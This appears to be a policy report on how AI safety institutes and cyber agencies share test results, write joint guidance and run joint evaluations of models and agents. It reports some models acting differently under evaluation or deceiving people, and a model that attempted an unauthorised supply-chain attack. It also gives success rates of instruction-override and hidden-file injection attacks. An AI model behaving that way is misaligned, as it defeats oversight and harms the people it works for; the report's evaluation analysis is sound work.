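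The recommendations are organised by stage, from design to operation. Designers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity and build in points where a person must approve the next step. Developers should test agents in isolated environments and try to make them misbehave. Organisations that deploy an agent should give it little access at first and more as they learn how it behaves. Operators should monitor the agent, and people should decide in advance which actions need human approval, so that the agent never decides this itself.

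The agencies make more than 100 such recommendations and don't rank them. A small hospital could not carry them all out. Its manager would get more from the main advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all.

That advice fits awkwardly with the rest of the guide. The agencies begin by noting that AI agents already work in defence and critical infrastructure, and many of their recommendations cover high-impact actions that an agent on low-risk tasks would never take. They presumably expect many readers to ignore the main advice and want to limit the damage.

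The agencies are cautious partly because current tests are weak. Results can change with small differences in wording and may not reflect real use, which the agencies say makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and they recommend capability elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance. But the guide contains no test results, and it mentions that some systems have deceived people without specifying which systems or how often.

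The agencies also argue that AI security should be part of ordinary cyber security. This makes the guide easier to apply, since most organisations already have someone who manages passwords and access. The approach works less well for deception by AI systems, a problem that doesn't arise with tools such as firewalls because they have no goals to conceal.

Even the wording of an agreed text can change between editions. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's web edition of *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), dated 21 July, came out almost twelve weeks after the original. The Australian text recommends adopting agents "with security in mind", while the Canadian one recommends doing so "cautiously by carefully assessing" their use. The difference is slight, but it is in the guidance itself, not just in a covering announcement. A lead agency could prevent this by naming one edition as authoritative.

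### A call to action

On 22 June, the heads of the same six agencies signed the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' statement *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) in their own names. In its three pages, they told business leaders that frontier models, the most capable ones, will transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They asked leaders to take five steps, none of which they claimed was new: expose fewer systems to the internet, install updates faster, replace unsupported systems, tighten access and rehearse for incidents.

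The statement names no model and describes no attack, so newspapers supplied context. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) mentioned the warning alongside Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos models were unusually good at finding software flaws. Muncaster's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (2026) described the statement as a rare call to action and quoted two security companies that approved of it and sell protection against such attacks.

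An agency that signs the guide vouches for a long list of technical measures, which its engineers can check, while an agency head who signs the statement endorses a forecast and some familiar advice. The statement is quicker to agree on and much more likely to reach a company's board, but the company's engineers would learn almost nothing from it. It will also be hard to tell later whether the forecast was right, because the signatories didn't say how they would measure "transforming".

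CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reported numerous incidents in which attackers had used AI agents against American government bodies and critical infrastructure. CISA found that the agents made attacks faster and more numerous, but that attackers were still using the same techniques against the same kinds of flaw. So the June signatories were right about speed but may have overstated how different the attacks would be. CISA also named five of the attackers' tools, including PentAGI and HexStrike, and published the alert without foreign co-signers.

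### From San Diego to the Network's first guidance

The institutes took a slower route. After the San Diego meeting of December 2025, the Network published eight points of consensus in February 2026. Besides stating a test's purpose and methods, members agreed that evaluators should:

- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its normal performance, and set up the test accordingly
- check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts
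- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists
- give uncertainty estimates and test under realistic conditions
- consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

Besides how much to disclose, the AI Security Institute listed four questions that the participants had left open: whether every test should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm, what an evaluator with little money should do first, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system when most methods are for the model inside it.

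Meanwhile, CAISI had written its own draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer marks. It has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), presented researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents perform.

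The American and British accounts of the February consensus differ in emphasis. The British institute presented it as the product of discussions among members. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said the consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including the draft. NIST added that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Both accounts may be accurate, since CAISI hosted the meeting and was already well into drafting a text.

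As Network Coordinator, the UK led the work of turning the points into guidance, which the Network completed in July, about seven months after San Diego. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a 20-page document for third-party evaluators, testers who work for neither the developer nor the user. It refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 about ten times and still cites the first public draft. Starting from one member's text saved the others a lot of work, but it also means the Americans could change much of the detail behind the Network's guidance by revising their own document.

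### How an evaluator would use it

Suppose a hospital group in Nairobi asks a local testing company to compare two models at answering questions about drug interactions.

The company first writes down why it is testing and exactly what it will measure. For example, it could write "identifying dangerous combinations of commonly prescribed drugs" rather than "medical knowledge", which is too vague, and note that the test does not cover doses for children.

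It then looks for an existing benchmark. Under the Network's guidance, evaluators should read some of the questions themselves and check that they are neither too easy nor too hard. They should also consider whether the questions were in the models' training data, which would inflate the scores.

The protocol, the full procedure for the test, comes next. Both models' answers must be marked in the same way. The prompts may differ, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look worse than it is. If a third model marks the answers, people should also mark a sample and compare the results.

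The company can now try different prompts and settings, but it must not practise on the questions for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using a handful of questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 500 questions, that could mean 5 for exploring, 375 for tuning and 120 for the final test.

This protects the result from overfitting, which is tuning a prompt until it suits particular questions and little else. It also makes the result less precise. If a model gets 80% of the final 120 questions right, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 120)), so the hospital might be unable to tell a model that scores 80% from one that scores 84%. With all 500 questions, the margin would be about 3.5 points. The Network adds in a footnote that the number of questions in each set matters more than the percentages,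 which is important for a company with a small benchmark.

The remaining steps are mostly routine. The company labels each version of its code, starts with small runs and keeps full logs, including which provider served the model. It then reads transcripts for signs that the model found the answers online, refused harmless questions or recognised that it was taking a test, or that the provider served a weaker version of the model. If the scores differ greatly from published ones, the company should find out why before reporting anything.

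### What the guidance leaves out

All this would help the hospital, but it would do little to help a government decide whether a model is dangerous. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the summary of the guidance by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists what the guidance excludes. The table pairs each exclusion with a question a government might need to answer.

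| Left out | A question it could help to answer |
|---|---|
| Interpreting results | Is a model that scores 70% on a hacking test too risky to release? |
| Tests of agents | Can the model break into a network if it works alone for several hours? |
| Safeguard tests, or red-teaming | How hard is it to get help that the model should refuse to give? |
| Propensity tests | How often does the model deceive users when nobody has asked it to? |
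| Human uplift studies | Does a beginner get further with the model than with a search engine? |
| Expert capability assessments | Can the model do a virologist's work to a professional standard? |
| Open-world evaluations | How well does the model handle long, untidy tasks outside a laboratory? |
| Building new tests | What can an evaluator do if no existing test measures the danger? |

The Network says it kept the scope narrow because new evaluators will probably run automated tests first. The science is also young. NIST wrote in January that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge", and the Network's guidance leaves open how to detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. Another reason for the narrow scope is that detailed advice on safeguard tests could teach readers how to get past safeguards.

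None of these reasons explains very well why the members left out the interpretation of results. The subject isn't secret, and the American draft has a part on analysis and reporting. The July guidance also leaves out, or nearly leaves out, three of the February points: separate reports, clear headline findings and testing in different languages. The Network may simply have wanted to avoid repeating NIST. But ten members had to agree on the text, and they are likely to disagree most about interpretation. The European Commission can use test results to enforce a law, while CAISI has instructions to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. It is easier for them to agree on how to keep a log than on what score should concern a regulator.

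A defender of the Network would say it started with a narrow scope to build trust. Its members now have an agreed vocabulary and some practice drafting together, and the AI Security Institute says their next guidance will give particular attention to agents. Some members are already doing more in smaller groups. The British and American institutes wrote a joint paper on analysing logs, which the Network's guidance recommends. The cyber agencies' first joint guide of 2020 was also uncontroversial, and by 2026 sixteen agencies could sign an advisory about China-linked hackers.

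A sceptic would answer that the members agreed only where little was at stake, and most of the record so far supports this. Singapore, Canada and France each published an answer to one of the open questions, but under their own names. The British institute also wrote alone when it had something more urgent to say. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published in October, warned that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and set out what developers most urgently need, while stressing that the institute did not want to impose requirements. The cyber comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the Five Eyes had trusted one another for decades by 2020. The Common Criteria members, a more varied group like the Network, instead lowered the general limit on what they recognise.

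The narrow start will have been worth it if the guidance on agents explains what a worrying result looks like. If the guidance only gives more instructions for running tests, that would suggest the members have reached the limit of what they can agree on.

### Who should sign a warning about a dangerous model?

So far, neither the cyber agencies nor the AI safety institutes seem to have issued a joint warning that names a particular model, but one of the groups may eventually have to. If the British institute found that a newly released model could take over a typical hospital network without human help, it could ask the cyber agencies to issue the warning, turn to the other institutes, or try to involve both.

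The institute would probably know about the danger first, because it tests models before release, while cyber agencies learn much of what they know from attacks. But the cyber agencies are better prepared to publish quickly, because they have standing contacts, mailing lists and years of practice at releasing a text in several countries on the same day. The Network took seven months to produce guidance that criticised nobody. A single institute can move faster. The AI Security Institute (2026) dated its letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, 29 November, and Downing Street published it the next day.

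Both groups also have secrets to protect. The Five Eyes agencies have intelligence about what hackers are planning, which they can compare with the finding, while the institutes mostly hold companies' secrets. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute relies on companies' goodwill. A company that felt ambushed by a public warning could therefore refuse access to its next model, though this would be harder if several governments had signed. An intelligence agency, however, might want to keep quiet about a model's abilities because it hopes to use them, just as it sometimes keeps a software flaw secret.

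Neither AI safety institutes nor cyber agencies have all the expertise that joint guidance needs. An institute can say what the model did, in how many attempts and with how much help, but it has less experience than a cyber agency in telling a hospital which systems to disconnect immediately. For a model that helps people make a biological weapon, the cyber agencies would have little to add, and their signatures could mislead readers about who had checked the claim.

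There seems to be no polling on whether the public would believe the institutes or intelligence agencies more. The institutes have an advantage because they publish their methods and results, which the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes as a way to build trust. Intelligence agencies can rarely show their evidence. But people who know that CAISI also promotes American interests may be more suspicious when it says nothing about an American model than when it comments on a Chinese one. Britain's AI Security Institute had an embarrassing incident in which the model Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack. The institute published an analysis in October, which probably helped its credibility more than silence would have.

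The Network reaches further beyond the English-speaking world, but it still leaves out many governments that want a say. Germany decided in June to create an institute, but *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) notes that the government has not yet decided what happens when the institute's researchers find a serious risk. In September, more than 30 mostly European countries called for mandatory testing before release and for incident reporting, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). The cyber agencies can also recruit signatories outside the Five Eyes, as the advisory on China-linked networks showed. For a warning about hospital networks, Germany's cyber agencies would be more useful signatories today than an institute that does not yet have a home.

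The best choice depends on the danger.

| Subject of the warning | Who should lead | Who else should sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are already using an AI tool | A cyber agency | Other cyber agencies, and an institute if it has tested the tool |
| Tests show a new hacking ability, but no attacks have followed | An institute and its national cyber agency together | Both kinds of body in other countries |
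| A model gives real help with biological or chemical weapons | An institute | Health or weapons specialists, and other institutes that have seen the evidence |
| A model evades its operators' control | An institute | Cyber agencies, for advice on containing it |

Different kinds of agencies can sign the same guidance within one country. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports an American example from October. When guidance is international, each additional agency has to approve it, and perhaps another minister does too. The British institute and the NCSC could therefore publish a short first warning about the hospital case and let partners add their names later.

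The text should also state who vouches for each part, as the covert networks advisory did. The institute could sign for the test results, and the cyber agencies for the advice to hospitals. A foreign agency that had not tested the model could then endorse only the advice. This would be particularly useful to the European AI Office, which can fine developers. If the Office signed a statement that a model was dangerous, the developer might argue that it had prejudged the case.

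## How to decide what AI test information to share with allies

A foreign institute can't sensibly endorse a warning about a model unless it knows something about the tests behind it. For the most advanced models, that information usually originates with the American and British institutes, the two members of the Network that have agreements to test leading models before release. Most of the other eight members have no such agreements, although people in their countries will use the same models.

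### How institutes get early access

The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. These voluntary agreements allowed CAISI, as the institute was then called, to test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released to the public. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, which shows testers what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen on classified systems.

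The British institute, UK AISI, also depends on companies' consent. It says Anthropic and OpenAI have given it tools and details of their safeguards that they don't publish. These details make its tests more thorough, but they would also be useful to an attacker.

Outsiders know little about the confidentiality terms. Neither government seems to have published its agreements, and NIST did not mention foreign partners in its May announcement. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the technology minister declined to give "a running commentary" on which models the British institute was testing. An ally therefore can't tell whether silence means the testers found nothing or a contract stops them talking. Before relying on a partner for warnings, the ally should ask whether the partner may pass results to foreign governments and whether the company must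 agree each time.

Institutes can also lose access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that in September 2026 Anthropic left the British institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, with its model Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after months of talks, but still had no access to 5.1.

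### Two questions to ask before sharing

Lara Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, proposed a way for the UK and US AI safety institutes to decide what to tell other institutes (*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, 2025). She starts with information worth sharing because it would improve other institutes' work, build trust or bring governments closer to agreement. She then asks whether it includes company secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or misuse it.

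Each of the two questions can be answered "no", "unclear" or "yes". If both answers are "no", the institute should share the information with the whole Network by default. If either answer is "yes", it should hold the information back for now, or perhaps share it with one trusted ally. Otherwise, it should decide case by case, according to its own country's priorities.

Thurnherr sorts the main kinds of information as follows.

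| Decision | Information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Definitions of an AI incident; standards for evaluations and for estimating risk; evaluation software; research agendas and lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Preliminary research; forecasts of risks and capabilities; detailed evaluation methods; test results, once the model is out |
| Hold back, or share bilaterally | Test results before release; access to an unreleased model; model weights and other trade secrets; reports of cyber-attacks on AI companies |

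Institutes give up little by telling partners how much damage should count as an AI incident, and a common definition would make a later reporting system easier to build. Evaluation software such as Inspect, the British institute's testing platform, lets a small institute run tests without writing its own tools. It is harder to decide whether to share detailed methods because they may include capability elicitation techniques, and a technique that improves a model's performance on a hacking test could also help a hacker.

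Timing matters most when an institute decides whether to share test results. Before a model's release, competitors may learn from a score what a company is about to release. After release, competitors can test the model themselves, so sharing the results gives away less, though a detailed report may still annoy the company or help an attacker.

Thurnherr also mentions some drawbacks of sharing harmless information. Sharing takes staff time, a strategy is hard to change once many institutes have adopted it, and institutes that all copy one method may all miss the same problem. She leaves these drawbacks out of her framework, which she calls provisional, and says that each category needs to be split into finer ones.

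A bigger weakness of the framework is that benefits count only at the start. After that, a "yes" to either question leads to the same answer, whether the information would save a partner a week's work or warn it of a catastrophe. The framework also treats the Network as a single recipient, although a Kenyan policy office and the European AI Office would use the same result very differently.

### The Canadian approach

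Thurnherr wrote for the two institutes that hold most of the information. The Canadian institute is more likely to receive it, and its 2026 paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, favours openness more than Thurnherr does. The paper, published by the institute's parent department, ISED, makes "maximize transparency" the default. It asks evaluators to share the purpose, methods and uncertainty of their tests, as the Network's members agreed after San Diego, and also the version of the model they tested and any conflict of interest.

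The Canadian paper proposes withholding dangerous material in test questions, adversarial techniques that could help an attacker, and enough of a test's questions, even harmless ones, to keep the test useful. Published questions can end up in later models' training data. Developers can also generate similar questions from them, so the paper suggests that evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion. Thurnherr does not discuss this problem.

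ISED then distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand a result but nothing that would help someone misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments, can receive more under suitable controls. The developer may need everything, including details of any weakness. ISED lists the Network's members among the bodies that could securely receive jailbreaking methods. Thurnherr would share such methods case by case at most, and would probably withhold any that gave an attacker real help.

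The Canadian advice is also incomplete, because it does not list company secrets among the things to withhold and has no separate rule for results obtained before a model's release. These omissions are minor for an institute that tests public models, but one that needs a company's permission to test can't ignore them.

### A dangerous finding before release

Imagine that the British institute tests an American company's model three weeks before its release. Twenty people with no relevant training use the model to try to plan a difficult step in producing a dangerous virus. Fourteen succeed, compared with 3 of another 20 who have only a search engine. The table applies both approaches to different parts of this finding.

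| What the institute could share | Thurnherr's framework | Canadian advice |
|---|---|---|
| The result, before release | Hold back, or tell one trusted ally | Tell the developer; trusted governments may also receive it |
| The result, after release | Decide case by case | Publish it, with its uncertainty and limits |
| The prompts and transcripts | Hold back | Give them to the developer, and to vetted recipients only if they need them |
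| How the institute designed the test | Decide case by case | Publish a general description |
| Access to the model | Hold back | No specific advice |

The prompts show why Thurnherr wanted finer categories. She places detailed methods in the middle group, but prompts that get a model to help with a virus would clearly assist misuse, so they belong in the most restricted group under her second question. The two approaches differ most on the first row, where a Korean or Kenyan institute might learn of the danger before release under the Canadian advice but would hear nothing under Thurnherr's default.

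It is better to start by asking what the recipient would do with each part. If South Korea's health ministry knew that a model due for release on the 21st gave beginners real help with a biological weapon, it could ask the company about its safeguards and tell firms that sell synthetic DNA to check orders more carefully. It would not need the prompts for either. Similarly, cyber agencies can warn each other about a software flaw without sharing the proof of concept.

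The British institute could therefore give the company the full finding on the first day and tell the American institute, which may be able to repeat the test. If the company fixed the problem or postponed the launch, the other members could wait for a fuller account. If it planned to go ahead without a convincing fix, the other members should get a short warning at least a few days before release. Some delay is reasonable because an early result may be wrong or concern a version that the company never sells. But the company shouldn't be able to prolong the delay by failing to reply.

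### What has happened since

Some later decisions fit Thurnherr's framework well. The British AI Security Institute says it made parts of its evaluation software public in June 2026. It has also combined two years of test results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which lets allies see how fast abilities are improving without a detailed report on each model. Alder reported for FedScoop that in June 2024 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its American counterpart. Thurnherr had this kind of sensitive exchange between two trusted partners in mind.

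The two institutes have been more open about Chinese models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes tested it together and published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model assessments NIST has listed since June all concern Chinese models. Thurnherr's first question helps explain this, since testers are unlikely to learn company secrets from a model that anyone can use. But an ally that relied on these publications would learn very little about the American models its hospitals may be about to adopt.

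American policy on cyber tests is much harder to fit into the framework. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), which requires agencies to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention allied governments.

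Thurnherr listed evaluation standards, including which models to test, among the things to share by default. The order makes part of the answer to which models to test secret. This may be justified, because a detailed hacking test could guide attackers, and developers could train on its questions. But the American institute can no longer decide whether to share this information using Thurnherr's two questions alone, because it has no authority to release another agency's classified information.

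Five Eyes intelligence agencies could share such results with each other, but that would not help the six Network members outside the partnership. It might not help the British institute much either, unless its cleared staff could use the results in their own tests. The classified process covers only cyber abilities, however. NIST says biological risks remain within CAISI's unclassified work, so a finding like the one about the virus need not become secret, although the May 2026 agreements do allow classified testing.

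Allies also have little public information about how the process works. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, it declined to give key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. It also objects that nobody has published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres and public criteria written by NIST. Public criteria would help allies more, since they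 could at least find out whether they qualify.

Some members of Congress want more openness for domestic reasons. After press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings, Senator Ted Budd asked officials to let it publish where possible. In his *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he accepted that the NSA played an important part in testing, but argued that published findings help American researchers and warn businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models. Allied institutes would also benefit from these publications.

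### Could the Traffic Light Protocol carry test results?

TLP labels would work well for the safer material. The British institute could mark a draft evaluation method TLP:AMBER+STRICT and send it to the other members. It could also add a condition, such as keeping a result private until the model's release.

The virus finding would need more protection than a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, because the labels have no legal force and do not override freedom of information laws. The company whose secrets were at risk would have no direct claim under TLP, since the label is an understanding between the institute and the recipient.

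TLP also governs only who may see information, and a company might care just as much about how a government uses it. The European AI Office could obey the label and still use the finding to open an investigation that ends in a fine. A company might therefore object to sharing the finding with the Office even if it did not fear a leak.

A stronger arrangement could use Executive Order 14409 as a checklist. The order makes the government's own access to models subject to requirements on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. TLP deals mainly with confidentiality and nondisclosure, and cannot enforce either. Two institutes could put the other requirements in a written agreement, with the company's consent where its secrets are involved, and still use TLP labels in daily emails.

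Software may reduce how much information partners need to exchange. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined, a non-profit whose tools support evaluations that protect the secrets of both developers and data owners, according to NIST. In principle, a Japanese institute could use such tools to run its own questions on a model without receiving the model or revealing the questions. The developer would still have to give permission, and NIST has not presented the project as a way to give allies access.

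### The case for wide and narrow sharing

Countries exposed to a dangerous model need a way to judge the risk, and most can't test it before release. If the British institute says nothing about the virus finding, Kenya may not learn of the danger until its citizens can use the model. Wider sharing also gives more scientists a chance to spot a mistake. If two institutes use similar methods and both miss something, the other eight can't correct them without seeing the work. Sharing would also make partners less dependent on one institute's access, which can disappear at short notice, as the Mythos 5.1 episode showed.

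The institutes have nothing to share if companies stop cooperating. A developer that expects ten governments to learn about its unreleased model may decide to show it to none, and outside the European Union few institutes could require access. As in a software embargo, every recipient also adds a chance of a leak. If each of ten institutes had an independent 2% chance of leaking a result, it would stay secret only about 82% of the time. Leaked prompts could help someone attempt an attack, and the institutes could not retract them.

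Companies might withdraw from testing if institutes share their results with allies, but there seems to be no public case of this. Anthropic announced in 2024 that the British institute had shared its Claude results with the American institute, and it signed a formal agreement with the American institute about two months later. This suggests that companies can accept some sharing if they know about it in advance, but one exchange between close allies, apparently with the company's approval, doesn't show how a developer would react if ten governments received its results.

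The case for withholding information because it might leak is strongest for prompts, transcripts and detailed methods, and fairly weak for a two-sentence warning. An institute should therefore share serious warnings widely and keep the dangerous details among very few people. To make this easier, it could ask the company, when negotiating access, to agree that findings above a stated level of severity may go to named governments before release. A company will probably agree to this more readily months before a launch than in the same week.

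## How to run joint AI evaluations and accept each other's results

An institute that receives a partner's test result has to decide whether to believe it. Joint evaluations can help. Two or more institutes run the same test, each with its own staff and often its own software, then compare scores and look for the cause of any difference. Members of the Network have run several joint exercises since November 2024, mainly to learn about testing, so the reasons for the differences are more useful than the scores.

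| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages |
| Early 2025 | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| Published July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia for hacking | Four main models, unnamed | Agent tasks in nine languages, and 119 hacking puzzles |
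| Published January and June 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | Three, unnamed | Twelve office, customer-service and personal tasks |

### Which details changed the scores

In the 2024 pilot, three institutes tested Meta's Llama model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they had set different limits on how much the model could write and used different rules for picking out its final answer. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which cut the model's measured error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%.

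The reading test, SQuAD2.0, includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model invents something. The US team scored 82.7 on a measure that combines precision and completeness, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their prompts, while the others gave it basic instructions. Debugging can't remove this difference, because it came from capability elicitation and no team had made a mistake. The teams had to report the range of scores and explain how they obtained each one.

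Only the US team ran the pilot's multilingual test. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the worked examples in its prompts were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

The 2025 language exercise tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, copyright and attempts to override a model's instructions. On average, human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most other languages scored slightly below English.

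Some of the gaps behind these averages are much larger. In Japan's tests, the attacks that try to override instructions succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, they succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English.

The exercise also tested a judge model, a language model that marks other models' answers. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu answers, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. When most answers are harmless, a judge can miss many of the bad ones and still have a fairly low disagreement rate. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people found 81 unacceptable, and the judge flagged 41 of those. In another set, it flagged 11 of 30. An institute that accepted a partner's automated marks would have missed about half of the bad answers in the first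 set and nearly two-thirds in the second.

Human annotators also disagreed with each other. A French and an English annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. The Canadian team found that a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense as a test in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.

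The third exercise moved on to testing agents. The Network published its results on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine of the ten members took part. The US did not, although the hacking tests used CAISI's version of one benchmark.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and data leaks, with 156 tasks in each language. An agent passed if, for example, it refused to make a fake identity or ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates of about 33% to 57% for one model, depending on the language, and 14% to 35% for the other. Two judge models disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, again depending on the language.

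A pass did not always mean that an agent was safe. In Farsi, agents often started a harmful task but couldn't finish it because they struggled with the translated tools. The Canadian annotators expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable, so a government that accepted the Farsi results would need to repeat the test after each major improvement to the models.

In the hacking tests, the three institutes changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Removing one of an agent's programming tools, for instance, had a small effect because the agent usually found a way around it. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, mattered for one model only. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on the easier benchmark fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed, perhaps because its other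 settings already limited its randomness. (The closing summary swaps the two models by mistake.)

Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) produced almost no extra successes. But errors in the test environment made some attempts fail. One task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and this alone made four of ten attempts fail. Signs of technical faults appeared in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, but the scores probably understate what the models could do.

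### Singapore and Korea test the same agents

The 2026 exercise gives the clearest evidence of how much a score can depend on the tester. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) first reported it in January, and the full paper followed in June. The two institutes used the same twelve tasks, three models, marking criteria and judge model, but each built its own software to run the tasks and tested each model ten times on each task.

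In one task, an agent must schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the last meeting. The notes mention that the agent's employer is thinking of suing the other company. A safe agent sends this part only to colleagues.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Singapore's six tasks, Model B was fully correct and fully safe in 35 of 60 runs (58.3%) when Singapore tested it, but in only 21 of 60 (35.0%) when Korea did. Model B led on both correctness and safety in Singapore's runs, but in Korea's it remained the safest while Model A met more of the correctness criteria overall.

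The institutes' software differed in several ways that could explain this. Another model played the human user in both setups, but Singapore had it talk to the agent directly, while Korea's agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question. Singapore simulated some outside services that Korea used live. The institutes kept these differences on purpose, to see the same problem under different conditions, so they can't tell which difference lowered the score.

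The published counts show that one small difference between the institutes' results came from unfinished runs. On the Korean tasks, Singapore left out 17 of its 180 runs because they hit a limit before finishing, while Korea had no such runs. Counting unfinished runs as failures lowers Singapore's figure for Model B from 36.4% to 33.3%, closer to Korea's 31.7%. For Model A, both institutes then get exactly 20%. A sentence in the test plan on how to score unfinished runs would have removed most of the difference.

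### American and British joint tests

The British and American institutes have also tested models together outside the Network's exercises. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) called their joint testing of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet one of the first real signs of collaboration. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December 2024. The institutes tested both models before release.

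Those models are long out of date, but the arrangement is still of interest. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the results together. This covers more ground than having both run the same test, but it doesn't show whether they would have reached the same score on one. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 came in July 2026, after that model's release.

### The steps of a joint test

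Suppose the Canadian and Korean institutes want to know whether a new model can break into a small company's network without human help. The exercises suggest the following steps.

1. They write down the decision that the result will inform. The French institute advises evaluators to ask who will use a result and what finding would change that person's next step, according to the AI Security Institute. If Canada only wants to know whether to warn small companies, it doesn't need to distinguish a score of 62% from one of 64%.
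2. They fix the model: its exact version, where it runs, and whether anyone has compressed it to save memory. They also record which of the developer's filters are switched on.
3. They choose the tasks and check that each can be solved. A person or a known solution should get through every task in both test environments, which would catch a mistake like the wrong file name.
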